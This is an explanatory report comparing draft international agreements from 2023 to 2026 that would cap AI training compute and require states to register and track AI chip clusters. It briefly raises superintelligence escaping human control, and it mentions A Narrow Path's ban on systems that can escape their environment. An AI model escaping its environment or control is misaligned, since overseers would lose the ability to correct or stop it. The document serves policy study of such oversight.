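# Limits on AI training runs and reporting duties in published draft international agreements, 2023 to 2026

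## What are these draft agreements, and what do they try to limit?

Since November 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published six proposals for international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some read like finished treaties, with numbered articles and a ratification clause, while others are policy plans that lawyers would still have to turn into treaties. Most would also make states or companies declare their large collections of AI chips, so that somebody can check how the chips are used. No government has adopted any of the proposals.

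Most of these drafts respond to worries about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The drafters think nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that building one could lead to human extinction. Experts disagree widely about the odds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts that chance near zero will find these drafts far out of proportion to the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American technical lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and costing industry money.

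### Training, running and counting

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them. The parameters start out random, and the model is useless before training. During training, a computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of word fragments, or tokens. The first large training run is called pre-training, and it gives the model a broad command of language and facts.

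Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues list V3 at 3 × 10^24.

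Post-training is any training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or to teach it to reason through problems. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, and Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. That figure and the one for V3 are both rounded, so they show only that post-training took less than half of the total. Scher and colleagues' draft would also count any training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

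Inference means running a finished model to get answers. The parameters don't change, and the arithmetic drops to about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, which for V3 means 74 billion FLOP per token. V3 would have to produce about 44 trillion tokens before its inference had used as much arithmetic as its pre-training. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing models, so they aim their limits at training.

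FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. NVIDIA's H100, a chip built for AI, can run at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic because it does many multiplications at once, and training consists mostly of multiplications. One H100 at full speed would still need about 96 years for a run the size of V3's. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed in their cost estimates. At that rate, 2,000 H100s would finish in about five weeks. The chips also have to swap partial results constantly, so developers normally put them close together with very fast links between them. At 2025 prices of roughly $30,000 a chip, 2,000 H100s would cost about $60 million, not including the building or the electricity.

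Because chips differ in speed, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Scher and colleagues work) converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s. Three servers with eight H100s each count as 24 H100-equivalents. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agreement puts a single H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

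A limit on operations also has to specify the number format, because chips can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and they run faster with short ones. MIRI's draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's count. The 2023 treaty, the earliest of the six, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and has no rule for converting other formats. Developers mostly train in 16 bits or fewer, so that definition would have to be fixed before anyone could enforce it.

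### Why computation?

The drafters fear AI capability, and Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit it directly. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts from much the same premise, that nobody can currently predict an advanced AI's intelligence beforehand.

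By contrast, a developer can calculate a training run's computation before it starts, because the number of parameters and tokens has to be settled before booking the chips. For V3, the multiplication takes a minute with a calculator. The count also rises steadily during the run, so an authority that can monitor the chips can stop the run before it exceeds a limit. The 2023 treaty would have states practice stopping runs this way.

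MIRI proposes to control AI development mainly through hardware, because anyone can copy software, while AI chips depend on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Few developers were training the largest models when MIRI wrote its draft. By one estimate, about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

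Numerical limits also leave less room for legal disputes over definitions. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can test for. Under the draft, development that breaks the training limits without authorisation is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left them less room to argue over wording.

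Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, though, as the drafters know. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that held for five years, the same capability would need about 1/243 of the original computation. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. Some newer models also get better answers by computing longer at inference, which a count of training operations does not include.

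The drafts address this in different ways. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. The 2023 treaty would have its parties review the limits every year, on the stated expectation that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. Another proposal would also limit inference. Even with these provisions, computation is not a good measure of danger, but it is the one available before a model exists.

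### The drafts in order of date

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil wrote the earliest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), in November 2023. It is written as a full treaty, with the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban AI systems above a set amount of computation and, separately, ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. The second ban could end once an international agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications. Wasil also posted the draft on a discussion forum and invited others to strengthen it and describe the limits in more detail.

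Miotti went on to found ControlAI, whose staff published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase policy plan, in October 2024. Countries would first create laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international bodies to stop the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states, and only after that work on powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan combines computation limits with rules on behaviour, such as bans on AIs that improve other AIs and on systems that can escape their environment. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti presented it as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish. ControlAI has since focused on persuading individual countries to legislate, with a treaty to follow, as it explains in *The Direct Institutional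 Plan*.

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argues for closing "the gates" to human-level general AI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. The essay is dated 5 March 2025, but it is the fourth version of a text that goes back to November 2023. It contains no treaty articles, though an appendix sketches one way to put the idea into practice. Of these proposals, only Aguirre's would limit inference as well as training. He counts the training of every neural network that contributed to an AI's output as part of the computation behind that output.

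The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, also from March 2025, differs from the other five proposals. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, recommended it at the end of *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals. Development could continue under audit, and states would halt it only if the AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged that it was coming too close to a loss of human control. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an article for *TIME* magazine, says the treaty would not affect existing AI or future systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling. That makes it politically the easiest of the six to imagine, but it also depends the most on somebody recognising the danger in time, which MIRI thinks nobody can do. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the Observatory says only that it hopes to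 contribute to a debate about what such a treaty should look like.

In June 2025 Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues published *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, a policy framework for preventing dangerous training runs by controlling access to computing power. Scher and colleagues list it, along with Aguirre's essay, among the proposals to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready.

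MIRI's draft is the most detailed and exists in three versions. The earliest, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's technical governance team reworked it into a report by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published on 18 November 2025. The report has fifteen articles, most with notes and historical precedents, and appendices on how states might reach such an agreement in stages. A shorter conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) followed on 15 July 2026 under the same title, without the text of the agreement.

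The main numbers are the same in the website draft, the report and the conference version: the hard cap (the computation above which a run is illegal), the permission threshold (above which a run needs approval or monitoring) and the cluster size above which registration is compulsory. The website draft had already raised one of them, allowing unregistered clusters twice as large as the limit that the book called clearly safe. By MIRI's own arithmetic, if algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap left unchanged from November 2025 to July 2026 became about twice as permissive. But Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

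| Draft | Author | Date | Legal form | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty | Miotti, with Wasil | November 2023 | Treaty text | Ban large-scale training, human-level AI and superintelligence until an agency can build them safely |
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI staff | October 2024; later PDF edition | Policy plan | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years and build stable oversight |
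| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay with a sample implementation | Keep human-level general AI and superintelligence from being built |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Existential Risk Observatory | March 2025 | Recommendations for a treaty | Halt development if loss of control comes too close |
| Pause Button framework | Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues | June 2025 | Policy framework | Prevent dangerous training by controlling access to computing power |
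| MIRI draft | Scher and colleagues (report) | 2025 (website); November 2025 (report); July 2026 (conference) | Annotated text of an agreement | Postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades |

### Who would be in charge

The decision-makers changed between MIRI's versions. The website draft has an International Superintelligence Agency, in which every party has a vote and a 15-seat council decides mostly by majority. In the November 2025 report, an Executive Council of the United States and China sits above a technical body whose staff receive declarations and coordinate monitoring. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Miotti leaves the matter open, with the parties meeting yearly in Geneva and negotiating "in good faith" to create an agency. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with power to stop training runs and revoke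 licences, and adds international institutions in its middle phase, including a joint research project named GUARD. A ControlAI brief has the national regulator license data centres as well as developers. Aguirre's sample plan, in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, begins with the US government, which would ask companies to pause, would bring in licensing and would press other countries to follow. The Conditional treaty gives the decisive judgement to the AI Safety Institutes, and the Pause Button framework relies on regulators and export controls.

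MIRI's council has only two members, the United States and China, so it can convene quickly, but either member can easily block a decision. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a training limit overnight, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed to keep it. Under the website draft, a majority of the council could have kept it. Scher and colleagues accept this trade-off because no agreement works without those two countries, and neither is likely to let an outside agency do its checking for it.

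*A Narrow Path* faces a different problem in China. It assumes that regulators are adequately independent of political decisions, but Chinese regulators work inside a system led by the Communist Party. International inspections may offer a way around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects China's civil nuclear sector under treaty, even though that sector's regulators also sit within Party-led ministries.

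## Which chip clusters must be registered, and what goes in the register?

Inspectors cannot check what AI chips are doing unless they know where the chips are. MIRI's draft requires the most. States would declare every cluster above a fairly low size, keep the list current, ask permission before moving chips, and prove that they had destroyed the ones they discarded. The other drafts that give a minimum size set it much higher, and the Pause Button framework does not include a list of chip locations.

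### What MIRI's draft counts as a cluster

A cluster must be registered if its chips total more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has networked them to work on a job together. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so two neighbours with powerful computers don't form a cluster by accident. The third condition has no minimum speed, so it would cover people who pooled their chips across several cities over slow links.

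Scher and colleagues' examples of clusters that would have to be registered include NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (a single rack with 72 chips), three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and "every supercomputer". Two of those H100 servers have exactly 16 chips, so a laboratory could own a pair without registering them under the definition. But Article V of the draft exempts only sets below 16, which leaves the pair's status unclear. With newer hardware, fewer chips are enough to require registration. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip B200 server at about 18,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 18 H100-equivalents, so even one would have to be registered.

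The draft also states the threshold in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a unit from American export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. This means a manufacturer can't make a cluster look bigger or smaller by quoting the chips' speed for a different number format. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,440.

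Speed is still a rough measure of what a chip can do. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that operations per second don't measure the same work on differently designed chips. Groq's chips, for instance, keep their memory on the processor itself and can move data at 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times the rate of a B200. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters but think it matters less than speed. Speed is probably good enough for deciding whether a cluster must be registered, except near the registration threshold.

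Defining an AI chip is harder. The draft's definition covers chips designed mainly for AI and may include other hardware that can be effectively repurposed, with the details left to an annex. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on total capacity. The state must monitor any chips that could train or run AI and together exceed the threshold. MIRI estimates that three to ten consumer PCs match one H100, so a gaming arena would become a covered cluster at somewhere between 50 and 160 machines unless the annex excluded it. The drafters don't seem to intend this, since they write that a few old gaming consoles would not put anyone over the threshold.

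### What a state would have to do

Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each state must find its covered clusters, gather them in facilities that it has declared to the technical body, and submit a register of them. Scher and colleagues want the register to list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects (the links between chips). With current methods, training needs much faster interconnects than inference does, so these details help indicate what a cluster could be used for. The state must send an updated register at least every 90 days.

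Treaties have often started with lists like this. The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms in a classified side agreement.

Transfers have a separate rule because a state could move a lot of hardware in 90 days. A state must give the technical body 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and must wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips are going to another country, both governments must coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks that the move happened as described.

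The transfer rule covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum. Read literally, it would trigger a two-week international procedure if a student sold one graphics card built for AI. In the notes to the article, however, Scher and colleagues decline to register loose chips and ask states only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Negotiators would have to reconcile the rule with the notes.

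Broken and surplus chips stay in the register and count as working chips until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction by a method it has approved. Nobody may salvage or resell the parts without its permission. Without these rules, an owner could report working chips as defective and use them elsewhere. Chips fail regularly in large data centres, so operators would need a standing arrangement for destroying them and certifying the destruction.

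The most intrusive duty is to consolidate chips. A state may not spread its chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and the technical body can demand fewer sites. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller sets might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do, but would still own them. For the United States, however, the drafters suggest eminent domain as a possible legal route, which could let the government take an uncooperative owner's chips in return for compensation.

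Consolidating chips at fewer sites makes them easier to monitor, and easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues say consolidation would be unnecessary if inspectors could reliably monitor chips remotely. Current chips are not secure enough for that, and they expect robust mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they see no workable alternative to consolidation except destroying the existing chips.

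Article V sets the same 120-day deadline for listing chip clusters and for consolidating the chips, which looks realistic for the listing but not for the consolidation. The drafters think that states could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that consolidation could take longer because somebody may first have to build space for the incoming chips.

### From the factory into the register

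A list of existing chips would go out of date with the next factory shipment, so under Article VI of MIRI's draft the technical body would coordinate the tracking of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a registered cluster. If inspectors can't monitor a plant, it must stop making AI chips until they can. The technical body also oversees the closure of monitored plants and their conversion to other products. Article V lets small sets of chips stay outside registered clusters, but Article VI doesn't specify what happens to a new chip that a hobbyist buys for such a set.

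Scher and colleagues would start with the plants that make the main processors and those that make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in most AI chips. Few companies make either. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of how eight proposals would enforce limits on AI hardware, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and there are so few plants that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. China complicates this approach because it is building its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Groq's chips also complicate it because they have no high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would have to catch them where the processors are made.

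The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips within and between member states and refuse sales to anyone else. Rules for the machines that make AI chips would be stricter, and even a sale between two members would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips last only a few years, whereas a chip factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the agreement.

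The restrictions on outsiders reach well beyond AI. Members would need authorisation to sell non-members any advanced chip, which the draft defines as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. The processors in most phones and laptops qualify. Scher and colleagues count the right to make and own chips among the incentives to join, and it would be a strong one for a country that imports all its electronics. A government with no AI industry and no interest in building one could also see the restrictions as coercion.

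The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft sets no number, only the principle that production should cover replacing ageing chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. The limit is meant to prevent what the drafters call breakout, in which a member stockpiles chips legally, withdraws, and starts a forbidden training run before anyone can stop it. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only MIRI's draft and the Pause Button framework include production caps. Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips entirely as a fallback if monitoring proved infeasible, but they prefer to continue production for permitted uses.

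### Where the other drafts draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten cover four of the six drafts, along with four papers on verification. For *A Narrow Path*, they list a licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s and an upper limit of 10^19, above which the activity would be illegal. For Aguirre's essay, the corresponding figures are 10^18 and 10^20. Their table lists all four figures under processing speed, but a speed in FLOP/s can describe either a building full of chips or one AI model while it runs, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

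ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, proposes a "compute license" for cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. The proposal doesn't specify serial numbers, update intervals or notice for transfers, and it wouldn't require anyone to move chips. The scheme would be national, with a US regulator issuing the licences and the US government then pressing other countries to impose equivalent rules.

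Aguirre's figures probably apply to the model. He also wants to restrict inference, and the natural limit on inference is a rate. At 10^18 FLOP/s, DeepSeek's V3, which uses 74 billion FLOP per token, would produce about 13.5 million tokens per second. If the figures do apply to the model, a company could own 5,000 H100s and run many separate AIs on them without any one of them reaching 10^18 FLOP/s. Converting that rate into chips then gives only the smallest cluster that could reach it at full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten do attribute a register of chip locations to Aguirre, but a cluster would not necessarily enter it at 10^18 FLOP/s.

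One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s, so 10^17 FLOP/s is about 101 H100-equivalents. The costs below use MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and exclude buildings and electricity.

| Draft and line | Effect | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, possible later line | Registration | 7.9 × 10^15 | 8 | $250,000 |
| MIRI, current line | Registration | 1.58 × 10^16 | 16 | $500,000 |
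| *A Narrow Path*, lower | Licence for the site | 10^17 | 101 | $3.2 million |
| Aguirre, lower | Licence, probably for a running model | 10^18 | 1,010 | $32 million |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper | Prohibition | 10^19 | 10,100 | $320 million |
| Aguirre, upper | Prohibition, probably of a running speed | 10^20 | 101,000 | $3.2 billion |

The conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic throughout, which only MIRI's draft specifies. ControlAI's submission spells out what FLOP stands for but doesn't specify a number format. If a regulator counted 8-bit operations, about 51 H100s, rather than 101, would reach 10^17 FLOP/s.

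The Pause Button framework is the only one of the eight proposals in which Koopmanschap and Barten find no register of chip locations. The framework relies instead on tracking chips as they are produced, on export controls, and on cloud providers checking their customers. Koopmanschap co-wrote the framework, so he is unlikely to have overlooked a register.

The two remaining drafts regulate AI development. The 2023 treaty caps the total computation that goes into an AI. *Taking control (2023)*, a policy paper from the treaty's drafters, suggests starting the cap at 10^24 FLOP and leaving development below it unregulated. Such a cap doesn't correspond to any particular number of chips, because even one chip will reach it if it runs for long enough. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on audits of AI development.

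### A university with 64 H100s

Suppose a university has eight servers with eight H100s each in one room. The chips cost about $2 million, and researchers use them for language models, protein structures and climate simulations. Together, the 64 chips run at 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Under MIRI's draft, the basement cluster of 64 chips would have to be registered because it is four times the threshold size, even though much of its work has nothing to do with advanced AI. Within 120 days, the government would register the address, the chips' serial numbers and the links between the servers. It could declare the basement a monitored facility, but a country with hundreds of such rooms would soon run into the rule against having too many sites. The servers would more likely move to a larger data centre, and the researchers would log in from their offices. A failed chip would stay on the register until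 somebody destroyed it under supervision.

The university couldn't avoid registration by giving four departments 16 chips each. Scher and colleagues prohibit splitting a cluster for that purpose, and a fast campus network could make the pieces count as one cluster anyway. The answer would be less clear if the departments had bought their chips separately, years earlier, and had never shared a computing job. It would then depend on the speed of the network and on whether two buildings on one campus count as the same place, which the draft doesn't specify.

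Under ControlAI's proposal, the university needs no compute licence if the regulator measures computing speed at 16-bit precision, and it could buy another 37 H100s before crossing the threshold. But at 8-bit precision, the same 64 chips would run at about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the university would need a licence. The cluster is far below Aguirre's lower threshold at either precision. Under the Pause Button framework, no authority would record where the chips are, although the framework includes built-in licensing that could restrict what newly bought chips can run. Under the 2023 treaty and the Conditional treaty, the limits would depend on what the researchers were training.

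### Is 16 the right number?

MIRI's choice of 16 chips as the registration threshold balances safety against ease of enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the hard cap on a training run, so an unregistered cluster could break the cap only very slowly. But smaller clusters are harder to find. They expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy as well, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They settled on 16 partly because a lower threshold would be harder still to enforce, though they write that the technical body might have to lower it to 8. The body's head has an emergency power to tighten training limits, which also covers this threshold.

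Better algorithms would further reduce the size of cluster that states must monitor. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall from 16 H100-equivalents in November 2025 to about five in November 2026 and less than one by November 2028. No government could run a register at that level, because it would have to include ordinary home computers. So the threshold of 16 can last only if the draft's restrictions on AI research slow this improvement enough.

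Scher and colleagues also argue that a threshold of 16 spares hobbyists, which seems right, since very few people have half a million dollars' worth of AI chips at home. But a university department can spend that much from a single grant, and a start-up or a hospital might spend it on one or two machines. They answer that using one's own chips remotely is not overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. That is fair for a firm that would have been happy to rent, but less convincing for a hospital that bought its own servers so that patient scans would never leave the building. The draft allows gentler monitoring at sensitive sites, but the examples in its notes are military and intelligence facilities.

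Most of this burden comes from moving the chips, since sending in 64 serial numbers every 90 days is a small job. States could register clusters at 16 H100-equivalents and consolidate only the larger ones, but MIRI's draft applies both duties at the same size. The difficulty with separating them is the number of sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 H100-equivalents. Most of them presumably hold ordinary servers, but a threshold of 16 also covers smaller sites that this estimate leaves out. If every registered site is to be monitored continuously, as MIRI wants, some small owners will have to move their chips.

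Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version. States would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and then progressively smaller ones. Inspectors would begin with the sites that could train the most powerful models and would have time to build capacity for the smaller ones. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also allowed for the limits of verification, leaving out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

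The drafters worry that staging would give states more opportunity to hide chips. The unstaged version already gives every owner 120 days, and the first two stages take 40, which leaves 80 for the remaining stages. Staging would therefore make hiding easier only if the deadline for the smallest clusters slipped past day 120. That could well happen, given how long the drafters expect consolidation to take.

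## How large a training run does each draft allow, and why that number?

Five of the six drafts cap the size of any training run, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. In a post explaining its choice of limit, MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars.

| Draft | Hard cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the cap | Permission threshold (FLOP) | What the permission threshold triggers |
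|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | 10^24 | $1 million | 10^21 | Developer must show that it follows safeguards |
| MIRI draft | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | $1 million, or $100,000 | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Pause Button framework | 10^25, as an example | $10 million | None given | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | $1 billion | 10^25 | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27, including earlier models' training | $1 billion | 10^25 | Registration and reporting |
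| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No fixed cap | n/a | Left open here | Audits, with a halt if the AI Safety Institutes judge one necessary |

Miotti's 2023 treaty and MIRI's draft both set a hard cap of 10^24, but the treaty is much stricter. It would have states prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the cap, with no exception for existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. The treaty would require owners to delete these models, including downloaded copies. MIRI's draft lets everyone keep running them and limits only further training.

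The treaty's permission threshold is also a tenth of MIRI's. A run of 10^21 FLOP costs about a thousand dollars at MIRI's price, and its developer would have to show safeguards, for which the treaty suggests third-party audits and probabilistic risk assessments. That is a heavy burden for such a cheap run. *Taking control*, the policy paper from the same drafters, leaves everything below the hard cap unregulated, so they may not have settled whether to regulate smaller runs.

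The Pause Button framework's limit of 10^25 is less firm than it first appears. Koopmanschap, who helped write the framework, and Barten list it as a strict limit. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 only as an example of what regulatory proposals cite. It describes the figure as a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" when a developer crosses it, which could mean a ban or a closer look. The paper leaves the actual number to whichever body governs the regime.

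Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit training runs above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. They add that changes to a finished model would need a licence if they increase its capabilities, however little computation they take. They also describe Aguirre's 10^25 as a licensing threshold, but developers above it would only have to report their totals to a regulator, according to *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* with the proposal's main provisions. Whether a model needs approval depends on how autonomous, general and intelligent it is. A system strong in all three would need an approved safety plan before training, even if it used very little computation.

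### Which operations count

The drafts have very different rules for counting training operations, and the number format alone can determine whether a model is legal. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, while the 2023 treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. If a regulator counted four 8-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, V3's total would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 8 × 10^23, below the treaty's cap. If the regulator counted each operation as one FLOP, V3 would exceed the cap more than threefold. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by using the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so V3 is over the cap in any format.

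The drafts differ more on whether to count computation done before the run. MIRI's draft counts the operations in a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count recursively, including every computation that could have changed the result. For a fine-tuned model, the count includes the original training, the fine-tuning and any computation spent preparing the data. For a distilled model, meaning one trained on a larger model's outputs, it also includes the larger model's training. The count continues back through earlier models and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input.

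Suppose a start-up trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text generated by V3. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes another 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and V3's own pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under MIRI's draft, only the first figure counts, because writing text is inference. That figure is far below the hard cap but above 10^22, so the start-up needs approval. Aguirre's rule counts all three figures, which total 3.4 × 10^24, about 70 times as much. But his thresholds are so much higher that the start-up wouldn't even have to register.

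If V3 were replaced by a teacher that a company had trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP before either agreement took effect, MIRI's count for the small model would not change, and inspectors could still approve it if its training methods were on the approved list. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's count would be more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP, over twice his cap, so nobody could train it. Aguirre's draft can therefore forbid a run that MIRI's could permit, even though his cap is a thousand times higher.

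Aguirre's rule seems closer to what the drafters care about here. A student model can pick up abilities from its teacher that it could never have learned from 4.8 × 10^22 operations on ordinary text, which MIRI's count doesn't capture. But a model's ancestry is hard to trace, because much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, and a developer who collects it can't tell which models wrote it or how heavily a human edited it. Keep the Future Human would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and move towards totals that the hardware certifies cryptographically. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how that might work, with each chip passing on a "receipt" for the computation behind its results, back to the random starting point. They say the hardware is still a concept and needs years of research.

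The recursive count also applies to systems that combine models. If a company connects two models trained on 6 × 10^26 FLOP each so that both contribute to one answer, their training compute adds up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds Aguirre's limit even though each model is legal alone. Under MIRI's draft, connecting the models adds nothing to the count because it involves no new training.

MIRI's draft is stricter than *Keep the Future Human* about failed attempts. Developers often train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches of this kind, so twenty trials of 10^23 FLOP would add up to 2 × 10^24 and break the hard cap. *Keep the Future Human* leaves out versions that a human discards, so it would count only the 10^23 FLOP used to train the version that was kept.

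Two gaps remain in MIRI's definition. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate answers for the training process to score, and the definition doesn't specify whether those operations count. It also doesn't specify how to treat a series of runs on the same model. A developer could train one model in a hundred successive runs of 9 × 10^21 operations, keeping each run below the permission threshold while the total reached 9 × 10^23. An inspector would probably count these as one run, but the definition should make that explicit.

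### How long a small cluster needs

A cap on total operations and a limit on unregistered clusters work together, because a small cluster can still do a large run given enough time. Scher and colleagues chose their 16-chip limit with this in mind. They assume 8-bit training, which doubles an H100's top speed, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The doubling and halving cancel, so each chip completes 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen chips together complete 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, which means they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

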